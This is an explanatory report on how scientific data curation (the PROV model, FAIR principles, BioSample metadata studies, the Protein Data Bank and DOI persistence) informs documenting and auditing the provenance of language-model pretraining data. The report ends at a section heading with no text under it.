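# What scientific data curation teaches about documenting the provenance of pretraining data

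## What is data provenance, and what would an auditor use it for?

Data provenance is the record of where data came from, who handled it and what they did to it. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has published a data model for such records called *PROV-DM*. *PROV-DM* defines provenance partly by its use, which is to judge the quality, reliability or trustworthiness of a piece of data.

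A large language model's training data is mostly text. The model first learns from a pretraining corpus, which can run to trillions of words, and developers then tune it on smaller sets of examples so that it behaves as an assistant. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are numbers. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, notes that these parameters do not link back to the training data by default and that the major developers keep the origins of their data secret for commercial reasons.

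This leaves an auditor with little to work from. An auditor here is anyone outside the development team who checks claims about a model or its data, with or without legal powers, such as a regulator or a newspaper that suspects a developer of copying its archive. Scientists have spent decades on the related problem of letting people find, cite and check data they did not collect. How much of their experience applies to pretraining data depends on how developers make a corpus and what an auditor wants to learn from it.

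### How developers build a training corpus

Most corpora start with crawling, in which a program follows links across the web and saves the pages it finds. Many developers take their pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web crawls, and add code, academic papers and archives licensed from publishers. A licensed archive comes with a contract, and a code repository often has an open licence, but an ordinary web page may have no explicit terms of use.

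The later steps are unusually visible in Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute released the data and code along with the models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that started from 104 Common Crawl snapshots. Extraction software stripped the markup from each page and kept the running text, which gave 252.6 billion documents. Filters then removed spam and adult sites, pages of extreme length, pages with too many symbols or too much repetition, and pages without English text, leaving 38.8 billion documents.

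Small changes to the filters can have large effects. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *CuraWeb* that a common rule for removing pages with too few alphabetic characters also removes pages full of mathematical formulas. Of their 39.1 billion documents, the traditional rules would have kept 12.7 billion. Their revised rules, which exempt mathematics, science and code pages from this filtering stage, kept 34.2 billion. An auditor therefore learns rather little about a model's training data from being told only that the developer "filtered Common Crawl for quality".

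The Olmo team next removed duplicates. A content hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file's bytes, so identical texts have identical hashes. The team compared hashes and identified 67% of its filtered documents as surplus copies. A looser comparison removed 23% of the remainder as near-identical, and a final step cut repeated passages, such as page footers, within documents. This left 9.7 billion documents in the web collection.

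Developers who remove duplicates must decide which copy to keep. The Olmo team kept the most recently crawled page in each near-identical group. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on another openly documented model, describes keeping curated documents over Common Crawl pages, and newer documents over older ones. The same article could thus be labeled "web page" in one corpus and part of a curated collection in another. Both labels would be accurate, but each would identify the copy that was kept, which may not be the original.

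Mixing determines how much of each kind of text the model trains on. Ettinger and colleagues sorted their web documents into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, then trained many very small models on different mixtures to predict which proportions would work best. They also repeated text that their classifier rated highly. In one illustration, they drop the bottom 40% of documents and include the top 5% seven times. The final mix held 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Commercial developers follow much the same steps. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes extraction, rules, deduplication and model-based filtering for the web portion of a corpus of 20.7 trillion tokens.

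Post-training follows, though the boundary is blurry. Olmo 3 first went through "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, which already included the sort of instructions and worked reasoning that developers usually reserve for post-training. Another stage taught it to handle long documents. Post-training then used example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. Some of these examples were synthetic, meaning that another model wrote them. Tracing their origins therefore also requires tracing that model's training corpus, and Hohensinner and colleagues warn that both its biases and the uncertainty about its sources can carry over.

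### Metadata, repositories and the FAIR principles

Scientists describe their data with metadata, which is structured information about a file, such as its date, format, source and licence. Provenance is one kind of metadata. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives an image's size as an example of metadata that has no bearing on provenance.

Researchers usually deposit data in a repository, an organisation or service that stores it and gives others access. Repositories differ in how much curation they do, meaning how much people or software check, describe and maintain the data. GenBank, which holds gene sequences, and the Worldwide Protein Data Bank curate continuously. General-purpose repositories such as Zenodo and Dryad accept many kinds of data and require little description.

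Wilkinson, Dumontier and colleagues (2016), in *The FAIR Guiding Principles for scientific data management and stewardship*, complained that specialists often need weeks or months to gather the data for a single research question. They blamed a lack of care in how people create and preserve data, since the technology already existed. Their remedy grew out of a 2014 workshop in Leiden and consists of four principles, which the UK Data Service's *FAIR data principles* page sets out with their sub-clauses:

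- Findable: data and metadata have a unique, persistent identifier (a name meant to keep working when the file moves, such as a DOI) and appear in a searchable index.
- Accessible: anyone with the identifier can retrieve the metadata by a standard, open method, and the data too if they have permission.
- Interoperable: the metadata uses shared formats and vocabularies, so that different systems can combine it.
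- Reusable: the data comes with a clear licence, detailed provenance and enough description for a stranger to use it properly.

FAIR data need not be open data. The principles say that metadata should stay accessible even after the data is gone, and Wilkinson and colleagues argue that sensitive data can reach a high degree of "FAIRness" if its holder publishes rich metadata and clear rules for access. A developer could in principle do the same for a corpus it will not release. The principles also put unusual emphasis on making data usable by machines, because people cannot search and combine data at the scale modern science requires. This emphasis suits a corpus of billions of documents. The principles offer less help with verification, because they ask for accurate descriptions but do not assign anyone to check them.

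### Following one web page through the PROV model

FAIR calls for detailed provenance but doesn't prescribe a form for it. PROV provides one with three basic parts: entities, which are things such as files or web pages; activities, which use existing entities and generate new ones; and agents, which are the people, organisations or software that have some responsibility for an activity.

Take a town council's web page about flood defences. A simplified PROV record of its path into a model could look like this:

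| Activity | Entities it uses | Entity it generates | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl | The page as it stood that day | Archived copy | Crawler, acting for the archive |
| Text extraction | Archived copy | Plain text | Extraction software, acting for the developer |
| Filtering | Plain text, filter rules | Accepted text with quality score | Filter software, acting for the developer |
| Deduplication | Accepted text, its near-copies on other sites | Single retained text | Deduplication software, acting for the developer |
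| Mixing | Retained text, quality score, mixing ratios | Several entries in the training mix | Data team |
| Batching | Entries from many sources | Training batch | Training software, acting for the developer |

A training batch is the group of texts that the model processes in one update of its parameters. PROV's relations point backwards in time, so an auditor could follow them from a batch back to the council.

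PROV also treats the council's page and each version of it as separate entities, a distinction that a plain list of web addresses would miss. If the council corrects a wrong figure a month after the crawl, the live page no longer matches the training data, so a good record points to the older version. PROV treats the filter rules as a "plan", a procedure that an agent followed, so the record can also specify which edition of the rules applied. The CuraWeb figures suggest that the edition used can determine whether billions of pages are kept or removed.

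PROV doesn't specify how much to record. Even one entry for each of the 252.6 billion documents Olmo 3 started with would make an enormous file. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) presents a tool that logs training runs in PROV format and gives three reasons why developers seldom keep such records: the volume can slow the work down, integration takes effort, and the benefit is often not obvious to the people doing the logging. A record can also follow the standard perfectly and still be false, because each entry is an assertion by whoever wrote it.

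### Membership, composition and causation

An auditor may want to know whether a developer trained a model on a given document (membership), what kinds of data the developer used and in what proportions (composition), or whether certain data caused a certain behaviour (causation). These questions need different evidence, though people confuse them.

An auditor who has the corpus can check membership almost by looking the text up, after deciding what counts as the same text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed how much that decision matters in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained a model, collected 50-token passages that it could finish word for word from the first half, deleted every exact occurrence of those passages from the corpus and trained again from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. In many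 cases near-copies or shorter fragments had survived the deletion, and in others the passage was predictable, such as a counting sequence. When the team also deleted approximate matches, the figure fell to about 1%.

An auditor without access to the corpus has to infer whether a text was in it from how the model responds to that text. This works badly for single documents. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) cites several findings that such tests do not significantly beat random guessing on foundation models as training sets grow, so some researchers now pool evidence across whole datasets.

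Near-copies on the web also make membership tests less reliable. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, fine-tuned models on news articles, separately varying whether an article was present and whether near-copies of it were. They set their test to raise false alarms 1% of the time. When an article was absent but a near-copy was present, the test wrongly reported the article as a member in 99.70% of cases. The exact rate may not hold for a large pretraining run, because these were fine-tuned models of modest size in a setting where the test otherwise worked almost perfectly. The same logic still applies, though. A positive result can show that the model learned from some version of a wire story, but an auditor needs a record to tell whose version it was.

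To check what a dataset is made of, an auditor needs totals for each source, and the unit of counting matters. In Olmo 3's final mix, academic PDFs supply 13.6% of the tokens but only about 2% of the documents, because papers are long. Code supplies about 7% of the tokens and 14% of the documents. Totals from before mixing would also mislead, because the team repeated parts of the code collection until its 137 billion tokens became 409 billion. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together made up 0.04% of the final mix.

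Establishing causation requires more than either. Here, a behaviour is a model's response to given prompts, and a value is a stable pattern in what the model favours or refuses across many prompts. For example, declining to state a drug dose in one conversation is a behaviour, while putting caution ahead of the user's wishes across hundreds of differently worded questions on medicine, law and money is evidence of a value.

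Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, write the causal question as a comparison between two models:

I(q, k) = E[ B(q; θ′) − B(q; θ) ]

Here θ is the actual model and θ′ is the model that would have resulted from some change to training example k. B is a number that measures the behaviour on a query q, and E averages over any randomness in training or measurement. The formula is undefined until the auditor specifies the measure of behaviour, the change to the data (such as deleting the example or giving it more weight) and the training process that leads to θ′. Two careful auditors could therefore disagree simply because they specified the formula differently. On a small image classifier, where they could calculate the results accurately, Li and colleagues found that deleting examples and giving them more weight led to different rankings of which examples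 mattered most.

A complete and accurate record would settle questions of membership and composition, since both are facts about the corpus. Causation depends on how a model trained on different data would behave. The direct way to find out is counterfactual retraining, which means training again with the data removed or changed. Ettinger and colleagues put the training of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model at about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at market rates, and a full repeat would test only one change to the data. Attribution methods try to estimate the answer at lower cost. Both approaches still require the record, because nobody can remove a source without knowing where all its copies are.

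### How far the comparison with science holds

Science is a fair comparison because there, too, data passes through many hands and outsiders have to judge a result they did not see being made. Scholarly citation lets readers verify a claim, gives credit and traces origins. In *Data Citation for Large Language Models*, Silvello (2026) argues that training datasets are in practice "lost to citation" once a model has absorbed them, and that citing the training data behind an output is realistic only for open models with documented corpora. Silvello also calls data citation an unsolved problem in science itself, so developers who adopted its methods would inherit known faults.

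The most visible difference is scale. People can curate a protein database entry by entry, but software makes nearly all the decisions in a web corpus, so the record has to cover the software as well as the documents. Commercial secrecy also changes the incentives, since a developer may regard its data mixture as a competitive advantage, while Wilkinson and colleagues wrote for researchers who want to share their data and get credit for it.

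People whose work ends up in pretraining data may also be unwilling to have it used. Unlike a scientist who chooses to deposit a dataset, someone who publishes a web page may never learn that a crawler took it. For its academic PDFs, the Olmo team used a crawler that identified itself, respected paywalls and obeyed robots.txt, the file in which a website states what crawlers may fetch. Respecting a site's settings is weaker than having the author's consent. A detailed list of sources can invite complaints from the people on it, which gives a developer a reason to keep the list vague.

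On this point archives may be a closer parallel than laboratories, since archivists have long collected material that other people made for other purposes. In *Lessons from Archives*, Jo and Gebru (2019) contrast the "laissez-faire" crawling common in machine learning with archives that start from a written statement of what they intend to collect. They recommend that dataset builders record what they add and what they exclude, as archivists do. For a web corpus, recording the exclusions is the harder part, because most of the material is rejected.

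Copying between sources is probably the hardest difference to manage. A scientific dataset normally has a depositor and a home repository, so a provenance record can point to a definite place. Web text often has no such place. When two-thirds of the filtered pages in a crawl are surplus copies, a provenance record can be correct at every step and still lead the auditor to a site that copied the text from elsewhere.

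## Did FAIR metadata make scientific data easier to reuse?

The FAIR principles assume that people will reuse data more if its metadata is better. Researchers testing this have had trouble measuring both metadata quality and reuse. There is solid evidence that scientific metadata is often poor and that searches miss data as a result, but the evidence that better metadata leads to more reuse is much weaker.

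### What scientists enter in the fields

*The variable quality of metadata about biological samples used in biomedical experiments* (Gonçalves and Musen, 2019) examined 11.4 million records from two databases, the US National Center for Biotechnology Information's BioSample and the European Bioinformatics Institute's BioSamples. Each record describes the biological material in an experiment, such as a patient's blood sample. Other scientists need these records to find experiments they can use, such as all those on lung tissue from smokers.

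The American database has a dictionary of 452 field names, and its documentation specifies what many of the fields should contain. Gonçalves and Musen picked 60 fields whose requirements a computer can check and tested the values in a 2017 copy of the database, which held 6.6 million records. Some of the fields require a term from an ontology, a controlled vocabulary that also defines how its terms relate to each other.

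| Type of field | What counts as valid | Values tested | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | A term on the field's list, such as "left", "right" or "ambidextrous" for dominant hand | 4,165,320 | 92% |
| Whole number | Anything a computer can read as a whole number | 163,535 | 74% |
| Date | One of several accepted formats | About 1 million | 74% |
| Ontology term | A term, synonym or identifier from the named ontology | 1,976,642 | 32% |
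| True or false | "True" or "false", in any mix of capitals | 7,585 | 27% |

The field for whether a person smokes should hold "true" or "false", but scientists had entered "non-smoker", "ex-smoker", "Y", "never" and many other variants. The field's design was partly at fault, since neither permitted answer fits a former smoker. The "medication code" field was supposed to hold a whole number, but it contained no valid values because people had typed drug names. The documentation never explained why the field should be numeric.

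These percentages measure whether software can use a value. A person could often understand the invalid ones, such as "Lung_squamous_carcinoma", which failed only because of its underscores. Valid entries can also carry no information, since the list for the sex field accepts "missing" and "not collected", and a valid "male" can still be wrong about the patient. Even with a fixed list, some people had filled in the sex field with "castrated horse" or "Department I of Internal Medicine".

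BioSample offers templates, called packages, that set the required fields for each type of sample. About 85% of records used a generic package that requires nothing. Gonçalves and Musen expected people who chose a specific package to write better metadata, but those records had worse values for every type of field except dates. BioSample apparently did not enforce its rules on what went into the fields.

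Scientists could also invent fields, and they added 18,198 new field names to the American database. Across the two databases, they labeled a sample's age in 33 ways. The European curators did better where they concentrated their effort. Using software that maps free text to standard terms, they got about 87% of organism names and 90% of entries for sex into a valid form. But 89% of the entries in their database were in fields that submitters had named themselves, where nobody checked the values.

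### Why FAIR scores disagree

Several tools try to rate a whole dataset automatically. The user supplies a web address or identifier, and the tool collects whatever metadata it can find there and runs a series of pass-or-fail tests based on the FAIR principles. Sun, Emonet and Dumontier (2022), in *A comprehensive comparison of automated FAIRness Evaluation Tools*, ran two of the best known, F-UJI and the FAIR Evaluator, on the same three datasets:

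| Dataset | F-UJI tests passed | FAIR Evaluator tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| GeoData, from the earth science repository PANGAEA | 16 of 16 | 17 of 22 |
| CORD-19, a coronavirus research dataset on Kaggle | 12 of 16 | 13 of 22 |
| NL-Covid-19, from the Dutch public health institute | 11 of 16 | 13 of 22 |

The gap comes partly from differences in what the tools test. GeoData failed five of the FAIR Evaluator's tests, and four of those covered things that F-UJI doesn't test. The FAIR Evaluator had no test for detailed provenance, so a dataset could get full marks from it with no record of its origins.

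The tools also gave different results when they tested the same thing. F-UJI treated GeoData's DOI as the identifier of the data. The FAIR Evaluator treated the DOI as the identifier of the metadata and the download link as the identifier of the data, and it failed the link for not being persistent. For CORD-19, both tools found a licence field that read "Other (specified in description)". F-UJI passed it because the field was not empty, while the FAIR Evaluator failed it because the licence was not given as a web address. Both tools missed the Dutch dataset's valid licence. F-UJI did not find the field, and the FAIR Evaluator rejected the first of two licence statements ("Geen beperkingen", or "no restrictions") and did not check the second.

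Later comparisons had the same problem. Lu, Wein and Werth (2026), in *Measuring FAIR Data Compliance in German Energy Research*, scored 384 datasets with F-UJI and a third tool, FAIR-Checker. F-UJI's reusability scores were 48% higher than FAIR-Checker's when they compared points, but 4% lower when they compared the "maturity levels" that F-UJI derives from its own tests. Interoperability was the weakest area on both tools. *The FAIR Assessment Conundrum*, a survey of assessment tools, found 345 metrics that did not quite test what they were meant to.

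Human raters can also disagree about how well data meet the FAIR principles. In *Assessing the use of HL7 FHIR for implementing the FAIR guiding principles*, two people separately rated two versions of a set of hospital emergency records, the original and one in a standard health data format. They agreed on 76% of the indicators for the original and 78% for the reformatted version. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, was 0.51 and 0.38 respectively, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. After a third rater settled the remaining differences, the original scored 63% and the reformatted version 86%.

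The FAIR principles allow all this because they describe aims and leave the technical requirements to each community. Some communities have recorded their choices in FAIR Implementation Profiles. *Comparing FAIR Assessment Tools and their Alignment with FAIR Implementation Profiles* (Valdestilhas, Windhouwer and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the profiles of CLARIN, a European network for language data, and ODISSEI, a Dutch social science portal. Both answered "none" when asked which standard they use to describe the provenance of their metadata records.

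The largest set of scores is discouraging. Samuel and Mietchen (2026), in *How did data sharing evolve in the decade since the FAIR Principles?*, ran F-UJI on about 210,000 dataset links from biomedical articles. They only included repositories that they had already judged to have fairly good infrastructure. The great majority of links used HTTPS, and these averaged 30 out of 100. Older types of link scored lower. A low score could mean that the metadata is poor or that F-UJI failed to find it, as happened with the Dutch licence.

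### Curation and downloads

There seems to be no published study that scores datasets for FAIRness and compares the scores with how much people reused the data. This gap is striking, since Wilkinson and colleagues published the principles ten years ago and many funders have endorsed them.

Reuse is also hard to measure. *Measuring research data reuse in scholarly publications using generative artificial intelligence* (2026) cites a survey of 1,769 authors that put data reuse at 54.3%, while methods based on citations imply 9% to 16%. Its own estimate, made by using a language model to read articles, is about 30%. Some of these figures are percentages of researchers and others are percentages of datasets, so they are not strictly comparable, but scientists clearly use a lot of data without citing it formally.

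Recorded citations are especially rare for social science datasets. Momeni, Saldanha Bach and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Data Citation to Repository Visibility*, looked up 401,659 of these datasets in OpenAlex, a large open index of research, and found no recorded citation for 99% of them. They found only a few citations for the Inter-university Consortium for Political and Social Research (ICPSR), an archive at the University of Michigan and one of the largest providers of such data. Yet more than 36,000 people downloaded files from ICPSR in 2020 alone.

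The closest thing to a direct study of metadata and reuse is *How do properties of data, their curation, and their funding relate to reuse?* (Hemphill, Pienta and colleagues, 2022). The team counted how many different users had downloaded each of 380 studies that ICPSR had released since 2017, allowing for how long each had been available. ICPSR's staff curate some studies much more heavily than others, and the most heavily curated ones had more users. So did studies with more subject terms, the standard keywords that curators attach. In a 2021 preprint, the team reported about 3% more downloads for each extra term. This makes sense, because more than two-thirds of searches for data use a keyword or phrase instead of the name of a study or its producer.

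Several things weaken the case for cause and effect. ICPSR decides how much work to put into a study partly by how much interest it expects, so popularity may lead to curation as well as result from it. Outside funding was more strongly associated with downloads than any type of metadata was. Externally funded studies had more than twice as many downloads, and funders also advertise their data. The result for curation level is uncertain too, since the preprint had linked the lowest level of curation with the most downloads. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of reuse. Studies that people could analyse on ICPSR's website had 25% fewer downloads, probably because many users didn't need a copy.

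### Do papers that share data get more citations?

More research has examined whether scientists who share their data get more citations for their papers. *Sharing Detailed Research Data Is Associated with Increased Citation Rate* (Piwowar, Day and Fridsma, 2007) compared 85 cancer trials and found 69% more citations for those with public data, after adjusting for the journal, the date and the authors' country. *Data reuse and the open data citation advantage* (Piwowar and Vision, 2013) compared 10,555 studies that had measured gene activity, adjusted for many known predictors of citations, and found an advantage of 9%. The samples differ, but the drop suggests that much of the earlier figure reflected other differences between the papers.

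In *The citation advantage of linking publications to research data*, Colavizza, Hrynaszkiewicz and colleagues (2020) used software to sort the data availability statements in 531,889 articles from two publishers, PLOS and BMC, into four categories. Articles that linked to data in a repository had more citations, by about 25% according to *The academic impact of Open Science*, a review of this literature.

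These associations may not be causal. Well-funded groups may be more likely both to share data and to write papers that attract citations, and authors may share more readily when they are confident in their results. Statistical adjustment cannot account for every such factor. Even if the associations are causal, they may have little to do with metadata, and a citation to a paper need not involve its data. The review reports that 6% of citations in Piwowar and Vision's study came from people reusing the data. That could account for much of a 9% citation advantage, but most citations were made for other reasons.

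The bigger problem is that these studies compare papers with and without shared data, so they don't test whether well-described data is reused more than badly described data. Much gene activity data is stored in the Gene Expression Omnibus, and Gonçalves and Musen cite earlier work that found this repository's metadata redundant, inconsistent and incomplete. If sharing data brought those scientists more citations, it did so despite poor metadata. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would improve the metadata for a random half of a repository's datasets and leave the rest unchanged.

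### What scientists say makes them reuse data

Surveys and interviews suggest that documentation matters, but so do other considerations. Hemphill and colleagues summarise several. In one, social scientists were most satisfied with data that was comprehensive, believable, well documented, and easy to obtain and work with. In another, researchers judged whether to trust a dataset by its producer's reputation and by how carefully the producer had prepared and documented it. ICPSR users told an interviewer that they preferred data from governments and other reputable institutions.

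*Seeing oneself as a data reuser*, an interview study, found four things that affected whether a scientist would reuse a particular dataset: the characteristics of the data, trust in it, how well it suited the project, and whether the scientist had the skills to use it. Several participants described the data's characteristics in terms of FAIR, and one openly criticized the approach. Metadata can help with trust and suitability by showing who collected the data and how, but it can't make a dataset relevant to a project or give its producer a good reputation.

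The reasons scientists give in interviews may not match what they do. Ithaka S+R's *The Usability of Research Data* notes that it is often hard to identify relevant data and judge its authority, because so few records carry any indication of quality. Interviews probably understate the difficulty of finding data, since scientists can't assess datasets that poor metadata has hidden from them.

### Repairing old metadata with language models

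By November 2024, two of the main American repositories for genetic data together held more than 860,000 projects, according to figures in *Extraction of biological terms using large language models*. That is too much metadata to correct by hand, so researchers have tried using language models. The results provide the best causal evidence in this area, because repairing the metadata leaves the data itself unchanged.

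*Use of a Structured Knowledge Base Enhances Metadata Curation* (2024) describes an early attempt to correct metadata with OpenAI's GPT-4. In the original BioSample records, 70.17% of field names followed the database's dictionary. GPT-4's unaided corrections raised this only to 76.79%. The researchers then gave GPT-4 templates from CEDAR, a project that builds metadata forms based on community standards. Human reviewers consistently scored the records corrected with templates well above both the originals and the unaided corrections.

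*Toward Total Recall* (2025) tested whether such repairs help people find data. It measured recall, the share of all relevant records that a search returns. Searches of the original BioSample records had an average recall of 20%. Recall rose to 44% after GPT-4 corrected the records using the data dictionary, and to 82% when it used the CEDAR templates. This is strong evidence that metadata affects whether people can find data, but the experiment did not test whether anyone would use the extra records.

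GPT-4 also introduced errors, sometimes replacing a correct tissue with a wrong one, such as "blood" with "lung", especially in long records. These errors are worse than the ones the repairs fix, because a misspelled tissue fails a format check and may look odd to a reader, while "lung" is a valid term that passes every test Gonçalves and Musen ran. Recall is a poor measure of this damage because it ignores how many irrelevant records a search returns. Anyone deciding whether to trust an automated repair would need to know how often the model replaces a correct value with a wrong one.

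Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes than GPT-4, which dates from 2023. *Automated Standardization of Legacy Biomedical Metadata Using an Ontology-Constrained LLM Agent* (2026) describes a system that restricts the model to terms from the relevant ontologies. This prevents the model from inventing a term, but it can still pick the wrong one, and the paper cites findings that models do worse on rare terms and when choosing from a large hierarchy. Somebody therefore has to compare a sample of the repairs with the original descriptions.

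### The Protein Data Bank

The Protein Data Bank is one of the best-known successes in scientific data sharing, and it checks its metadata much more strictly than BioSample did. Since 1971 it has collected the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large biological molecules. Depositors must now provide the positions of the atoms, the sequence of the molecule and the experimental data behind their result. A shared dictionary defines the fields, and many of them accept only a number or a term from a fixed list. For example, depositors must choose the experimental method from such a list.

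Software checks each new entry, then expert curators review it and raise any problems with the depositor. The archive also publishes a validation report for each structure, comparing it with the experimental data and with what chemists know about how atoms fit together. These checks can catch entries that are correctly formatted but wrong, which BioSample's rules would have missed even if someone had enforced them.

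This consistency helped Google DeepMind train and test AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. The team trained it on structures from the archive released up to April 2018. Because every entry has a release date in the same format, the team could also test the model on later structures that were not in its training data. Developers of language models often struggle to separate training and test data by date, because a web page's date may be missing or wrong and copies of the page may be older or newer.

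The Protein Data Bank is a single case, and metadata was only one of its advantages. Structural biologists largely agree on what a result looks like, many journals require them to deposit it, and AlphaFold also used large collections of protein sequences that other groups had built. A strong habit of sharing data also doesn't guarantee good metadata. When Samuel and Mietchen scored biomedical fields by how their articles share data, structural biology and genomics scored highest, yet genomics relies heavily on BioSample.

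Still, the contrast between the two databases fits the results from the repair experiments. Metadata helped most when a field had a limited set of permitted values and a person or program checked the entries. Adding a field or documenting a rule for it was not enough. For a training corpus, this favours a few strict fields over many open ones. Software can check that a crawl date follows a standard format and that a licence comes from a fixed list. It can also verify a content hash by recalculating it from the file. It cannot verify in the same way that a web page's owner granted the listed licence, because that requires going back to the page as it stood on the day of the crawl.

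## Do persistent identifiers keep data findable and unchanged?

An auditor who wants to see a web page as it was on the day of a crawl has to find the page and check that it hasn't changed since. Scientists use persistent identifiers to find articles and datasets, but the identifiers work only while somebody maintains them. They help much less with checking that the content is unchanged, which usually requires a content hash, an archived copy or both.

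### How a DOI works

The digital object identifier, or DOI, is the standard persistent identifier for research. An ordinary web address (a URL) identifies a location, so it can break when a publisher rebuilds its website. A DOI identifies the article or dataset itself, and a separate record holds its current location. The International DOI Foundation's *Resolution*, a chapter of the system's handbook, describes what happens when a reader clicks on a link containing a DOI such as 10.1000/140:

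1. The reader's browser contacts a server at doi.org, the resolver.
2. The resolver looks up the DOI in the Handle System, a worldwide network of servers that store identifiers, and takes the current URL from the record.
3. The resolver redirects the browser to that URL, and the browser fetches the page from the publisher's own server.

The record stays correct only if the registrant, usually a publisher or repository, updates it whenever the object moves. Many publishers register their DOIs through Crossref, a membership organisation. According to Crossref's *Updating your metadata*, members can change their URLs in bulk when they move to a new platform, but they must submit the changes themselves.

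The DOI Foundation's *Persistence as a Design Feature of the DOI System* attributes persistence to policies and agreements, which technology only helps to carry out. If an object is permanently lost, the registrant can at least point the DOI to a notice that explains this. If a registration agency such as Crossref fails, its obligations to the Foundation require it to transfer its records, and other agreements cover the Foundation's own closure.

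Even so, small mistakes can interrupt the whole system. In January 2015 the Corporation for National Research Initiatives, which managed the doi.org domain, missed a reminder email and let the domain expire. It renewed the domain the same morning, but the lapse affected up to half of all DOI traffic for at least part of the next 48 hours, according to Crossref's *January 2015 DOI Outage*. Crossref staff described persistence as "the result of a social contract" in *Problems with dx.doi.org on January 20th 2015* (2015). A surge of traffic caused another outage this year, which lasted about three hours, according to Crossref's *DOI resolution and deposit outage on 17 March 2026* (2026). Engineers noticed and fixed both outages quickly, but a record that a publisher forgets to update could stay wrong for years.

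### How often DOIs lead to a page

Klein and Balakireva (2020), in *On the Persistence of Persistent Identifiers of the Scholarly Web*, tested 10,000 DOIs sampled at random from more than 93 million that the Internet Archive had crawled. They requested each DOI in four ways, first from a commercial cloud server and then from inside their own research institution, which subscribes to many journals. They counted a request as successful if the final server returned a code meaning "OK".

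| Request method | Success from outside | Success from inside |
|---|---|---|
| Headers only, without the page itself | 75.4% | 70.6% |
| Plain request for the page | 53.1% | 76.1% |
| Request with browser-like settings | 70.7% | 80.3% |
| Chrome browser under software control | 87.8% | 90.2% |
| All four methods | 48.3% | 66.9% |

From outside the institution, 51.7% of DOIs failed with at least one request method, though Klein and Balakireva describe this in their conclusion as the share of requests that failed. Most DOIs worked in a browser. Many failures seem to reflect how publishers' servers treat software. About 40% of plain requests from outside ended at a redirect that led no further. Subscriptions mattered too. From inside the institution, 84.3% of DOIs for licensed content worked with every method, compared with 64.4% of the rest.

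The study is therefore weak evidence that articles have vanished, but fairly strong evidence that people and programs get different results from the same identifier. That difference would matter to an auditor with thousands of sources to check, who would have to use a program. The study also did not test whether the returned page was the right one.

### Repositories that close

A DOI can keep working after a repository closes if another organisation takes over the files and someone updates the record. Closures are common enough for this to matter. In *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure*, Macgregor and Davidson (2025) combined three registries to list 3,751 European repositories, past and present, and tested their addresses in June 2025. They classed 824 (22%) as dead, meaning that the repository had once worked but was no longer available at its address. For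 751 of these, the domain name no longer existed.

The interfaces that let software collect a repository's metadata were in worse condition, with 1,643 (44%) dead. Some repositories had moved and redirected visitors from the old home page but left the old interface broken. Macgregor and Davidson call a repository a "zombie" if it reopens at a new address without properly redirecting the old links. Its content may still exist, but a program that follows the old links will not find it.

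Macgregor and Davidson also searched a large collection of open research papers and found about 12,000 works that cited content in repositories now offline. Of the 10,375 works with usable dates, 2,801 appeared after the repository had apparently shut down. (The article gives this share as almost 37%, but its counts give 27%.) The shutdown dates are estimates based on the last copy of each site in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, and a site may have stayed online longer. Macgregor and Davidson suggest that authors cite from PDFs they saved years ago and do not check that the link still works.

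An earlier worldwide survey had similar results. Mannocci, Baglioni and Manghi (2022), in *Knock knock! Who's there?*, requested 13,356 repository addresses from four registries, and about a quarter failed. They checked a sample of the rest by hand and found that some led to pages unrelated to the repository. They tested the addresses only once, so temporary faults account for some of the failures. Both surveys tested repository addresses, not dataset addresses, so neither shows how many DOIs have stopped working as a result. They do show that links to a collection can break even when an institution supports it.

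### Why astronomers stopped citing dataset identifiers

Identifiers also work only if people use them. *Linking Literature and Data* (Accomazzi 2011) describes a system that the *Astrophysical Journal* introduced in 2004 to let authors tag the datasets they had analysed. Each identifier combined a prefix for the archive or mission with a key for the data, and editors could check it with a tool from the Astrophysics Data System, an index of astronomy papers. Links went through a resolver, much as DOIs do, so that they would keep working if the data moved to another archive.

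Citations using the identifiers began in 2005, peaked in 2007 and fell to zero by 2009. Accomazzi is not certain why, but suggests several reasons. Few astronomers seem to have known about the system, and busy authors tend to overlook a request for extra work. Archives did not always make it obvious how to cite a dataset. Astronomers were also used to naming the observation or the region of sky, which lets an expert colleague look up the data but gives software no definite link to follow. The organisers had hoped that more journals and archives would join, but this did not happen.

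More than 200 of the identifiers that authors used, from a 2004 special issue on the Spitzer Space Telescope, stopped working when the Spitzer Science Center changed its interface. Participation was voluntary, and nobody could make an archive keep its links working. Accomazzi preferred DOIs for the future partly because organisations that use them agree to maintain the DOIs' metadata and can be fined if they break the rules.

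DOIs are far more widespread than the astronomy identifiers ever were, but authors often bypass them too. In *Persistent URIs Must Be Used To Be Persistent*, Van de Sompel, Klein and Jones (2016) examined links in papers from two large open collections. They found 397,412 links to scholarly papers that used a DOI and 505,647 that used a publisher's ordinary URL. Some of the cited papers may not have had a DOI at the time, though the team thinks this is unlikely to change the result much. They suspect that readers click on a DOI, arrive at the publisher's page, and then bookmark or copy that page's URL.

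This is less of a problem for training data, because a crawler can record an identifier for every page without relying on busy authors. But a crawler that follows a DOI also ends up at the publisher's page, so it will usually store the ordinary URL with the text. If the publisher later moves the article, that URL will still point to the old location, even though the DOI leads to the new one.

### Identifying an object and fixing its content

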